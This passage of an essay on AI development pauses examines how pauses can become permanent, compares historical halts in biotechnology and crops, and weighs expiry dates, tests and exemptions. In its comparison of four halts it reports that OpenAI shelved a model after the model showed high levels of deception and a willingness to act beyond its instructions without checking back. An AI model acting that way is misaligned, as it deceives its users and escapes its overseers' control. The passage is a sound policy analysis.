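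People who still disagree could also trade. One group might use the Milky Way for a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and another, which wants as much happiness as possible, might take the other galaxies. Each could get almost everything it wanted. MacAskill once suggested giving everyone an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade, though Ord's count of the galaxies within reach implies about two each.

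Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy used in their own way, because neither gains much from a compromise. Trade also gives people an opportunity to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand some of his resources by threatening to mistreat animals on a huge scale. If people carried out even a few such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good from trade. Forethought considers the problem important but hasn't studied it closely, and notes that little public research exists, partly because learning about such threats can make people more likely to use them.

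Lukas Gloor, who has written about how to prevent extreme suffering, argued in 2018 that if careful, compassionate people control the future and have time to reflect, the world has already escaped most of the worst outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before such people are in charge, so work to prevent it can't wait for that reflection.

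## Can a slowdown be kept temporary?

Hanson's fear that a long reflection might never end applies to shorter pauses too. Suppose governments agree to stop work on superintelligence for two years, but there is a 5% chance that the halt lasts a century. Its average length is then

(0.95 × 2) + (0.05 × 100) = 6.9 years,

more than three times as long as anyone intended.

For people now alive, a permanent halt is almost as bad as a failed launch, because on Bostrom's figures it leaves them with about 40 more years instead of the 1,400 they would get from a successful launch. If a pause cuts the risk that a launch fails from 20% to 15% and then ends, average life expectancy rises by 70 years. If the same pause has a 5% chance of never ending, the gain is only about 12 years, before subtracting the deaths during the wait.

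Nobody knows how likely a permanent halt is. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal limits that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed expiry date. This wide range includes limits that could later be lifted.

### How a pause outlasts its reasons

Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to someone who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. The swimmer would agree to get in ten minutes from now, but feels the same way ten minutes later. Psychologists and economists call this hyperbolic discounting. People care a great deal whether something unpleasant happens now or a little later, but hardly at all whether it happens in ten years or eleven.

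This can go on for ever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch would do 10 units of expected harm whenever it happened, each year of waiting does 2 units, and further waiting doesn't make the launch any safer. People who gave harm the same weight whenever it occurred would launch at once. But if harm in the current year feels twice as bad, launching now feels like 20 units, while waiting a year feels like 4 + 10 = 14. So they wait, sincerely intending to launch next year, and then make the same calculation when next year comes. After five years, waiting has done as much harm as the launch would have, and they are no closer to launching.

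A pause can also drag on when everyone in charge is consistent, because the people in charge change. Bostrom points out that they are seldom very old or very sick, so they can usually wait. Suppose the risk of launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A 50-year-old who wants to wait ten years will be ready to launch at 60, when the risk is 7%. But if new 50-year-olds have taken over by then, they will want to wait longer because they have more years left. If the people deciding were always 50, they would launch after about 19 years, when the risk was below 3%. The wait ends in this model only because safety keeps improving.

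Institutions can also make a slowdown harder to end. In the 1970s, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US government organisations that had existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. An agency that enforced a pause would employ people to look for remaining dangers, and they would presumably keep finding dangers that could justify extending it.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, since somebody would eventually go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

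### Other ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. For example, a pause might come too early, and people might then decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar complaint about the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he thinks studying them would have revealed almost nothing about dangerous AI. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers so much to study.

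The early calls to slow down don't seem to have made anyone less receptive to later ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. But the labs hadn't paused in 2023, so this doesn't show what happens after a pause that people come to regret.

A pause can also create a backlog of unused improvements, because chips and algorithms keep getting better if the pause stops only the training of new models. Suppose these improvements make training four times cheaper each year. After two years, a developer with the same budget could jump straight to a system trained with the equivalent of 16 times as much computing power, and nobody would have lived with the systems in between. This is a problem for gradualists, since the delay would have replaced several smaller steps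 with one large one. Governments could lift the pause in stages, with something like Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap on each period's growth, but they would have to enforce the cap just when companies were most eager to catch up.

As training gets cheaper, the pause also becomes harder to enforce, and a long one may need much more intrusive policing by its end. Inspectors can watch a limited number of huge data centres. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can control them. Governments that tried would need to watch almost everyone, and he fears that a strong enforcement apparatus could push the future in a totalitarian direction.

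Other items on the list would reduce the benefit of waiting. Work could move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or into the military if the rules exempted national security. Patients would then wait longer for cures while the danger continued elsewhere.

### Who should do the pausing?

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says that nobody can currently tell who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months.

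A government moratorium could last longer, and is more likely to last too long. Bostrom thinks the risk depends on how the moratorium comes about. Officials who impose it for practical reasons can lift it on similar grounds. If it follows a political campaign that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful, few politicians will want to end it. He thinks rules allowing a launch once a system meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but that it would be hard to write the standards precisely enough.

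An international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because tight enforcement would stop development everywhere, while the least cooperative states would carry on alone if enforcement were loose. The ban still has an advantage over a national moratorium, which may leave military projects running. Bostrom is more hopeful about a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

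This order makes sense for someone who mainly fears that a pause will never end. But competition may end a company's pause before the company has made its system safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If that is right, the kind of pause least likely to become permanent is also too short to make the risk very small.

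### Four halts compared

Past halts give some evidence about which kinds end.

| What stopped | When it stopped | What people were waiting for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | A conference and safety rules | Most work could resume after February 1975, and US rules followed in June 1976 |
| US funding for certain virus research | October 2014 | A new federal policy | Funding became possible again in December 2017 |
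| EU approval of new genetically modified crops | October 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals for import resumed in May 2004, but hardly any for planting |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | A model that met OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 |

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The experiments might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Seven months later, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met in Asilomar, California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into formal rules in 1976 and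 relaxed them repeatedly as the feared accidents did not happen.

In 1978, scientists working with Genentech got bacteria to produce human insulin, and the FDA approved it in October 1982. Even if the halt delayed the insulin by the full seven months, it probably killed very few people, because diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cows. The rules that followed may have hindered the work more. Genentech's team could avoid the strictest ones because it used synthetic DNA. A rival group from Harvard used natural human DNA and had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment.

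The virus research was more divisive. The US government stopped funding experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It set no date for a decision and took 38 months to adopt a policy for reviewing such work. Earlier, in January 2012, flu researchers had agreed to stop some bird flu experiments for 60 days, but they didn't restart them for a year. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind.

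The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops after 1998, though it never passed a law to halt them. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. The rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. It has since approved dozens of crops for import, mostly as food and animal feed. But the only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially is still a maize that the EU approved in 1998. The company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell another maize for planting. The EU's scientists judged it safe in 2005, but Pioneer still had no answer twenty years after applying.

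OpenAI's delay was far shorter. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn't Quite Meet the Bar’* that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026), so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new model.

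This is close to the company-led pause that Bostrom prefers, and it ended quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the pause made anyone safer. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the new model had passed, all while under pressure from competitors to hurry. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, partly so that they can confirm such decisions.

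### Why some ended and one didn't

A halt can last even when people have said what would end it. Europe named the rules it wanted first, and its halt lasted even though it got them.

Comparing European imports with European planting is more informative, because the same institutions had to approve both. European livestock farmers rely on imported soya, much of it genetically modified, and would have struggled badly without it. Governments usually failed to agree on imports, and the Commission then approved them itself. Planting had little such support, because most European farmers could manage with ordinary seed and many voters disliked the crops. The Commission left applications for planting undecided. In 2015, the EU gave member states the right to ban planting on their own territory, and more than half used it.

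The other halts ended partly because the people who had stopped wanted to start again. Berg and his colleagues had careers in the field they were restricting, OpenAI had a product to sell, and flu researchers lobbied for their grants. The people who lose most from a medical delay often have much less power to end it, as Golden Rice showed.

The 1974 halt's narrow scope probably also helped keep it temporary. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, so biologists kept learning from the rest, and this helped them decide which precautions they could drop. A ban on all advanced AI research would cut off much of the evidence people would need to decide whether to lift it.

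Four cases can't prove much, though, and the dangers differed. Recombinant DNA proved safer than people feared. If an early experiment had caused an epidemic, the halt might well have lasted for decades, and rightly so. A long halt isn't always a mistake. Some Europeans may have considered genetically modified crops for years and decided against them.

### Expiry dates, tests and exemptions

Gradualists can try to keep a pause temporary by giving it an expiry date, so that it ends if politicians do nothing. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But renewal can become a habit. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 for three years, and it still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament always does. A closer parallel is the clause that Congress put into a spending law in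 December 2015 to stop the FDA from considering trials of embryos with heritable genetic changes. The clause lasts only a year at a time, but Congress kept renewing it for at least the next nine years, usually as a small part of a huge bill.

An expiry date helps opponents of a pause if they are organised and renewal needs a separate vote. It does little for people whom nobody represents. It can also end a pause while the danger is still as great.

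Tests that trigger release, as in Bostrom's last model, avoid that problem, but only if the people in charge act on the results. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and promised to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists developed a formula for safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used. By then many member governments opposed killing whales at all, so evidence that some species could withstand hunting no longer mattered to them. The same could happen with superintelligence if people came to oppose the technology itself, rather than only its dangers.

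Setting a deadline for the decision may work better than setting one for the end of the pause. In 1992, Congress set targets for how quickly the FDA should review new drugs and let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade, though it is hard to say how much of that came from the deadlines rather than the extra staff. The deadlines may also have done some harm, because Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

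Exemptions for urgent uses have the best record. During the virus funding pause, the NIH let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue. Five of those ten were on MERS, which was killing people at the time, and researchers needed animals they could infect to test treatments. The FDA also lets seriously ill patients ask for unapproved drugs and grants about 99% of requests, although the manufacturer must also agree. Exemptions are harder to design for AI, because the same general model might help design both a cancer drug and a weapon. An exemption for national security might also cover the most dangerous work.

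The latest proposals for AI combine some of these ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day period, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day version, Lifland estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

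These waits have a built-in end, so they are unlikely to become permanent unless the agency keeps extending them. For the same reason, Lifland thinks they are far too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an international deal, and prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. That condition is sensible if the risk is as high as he believes, but it has no date, and people who fear the launch could always ask for more confidence. A government that adopted it could at least write down in advance which results would be enough, and require a new public vote to continue the pause after those results came in.
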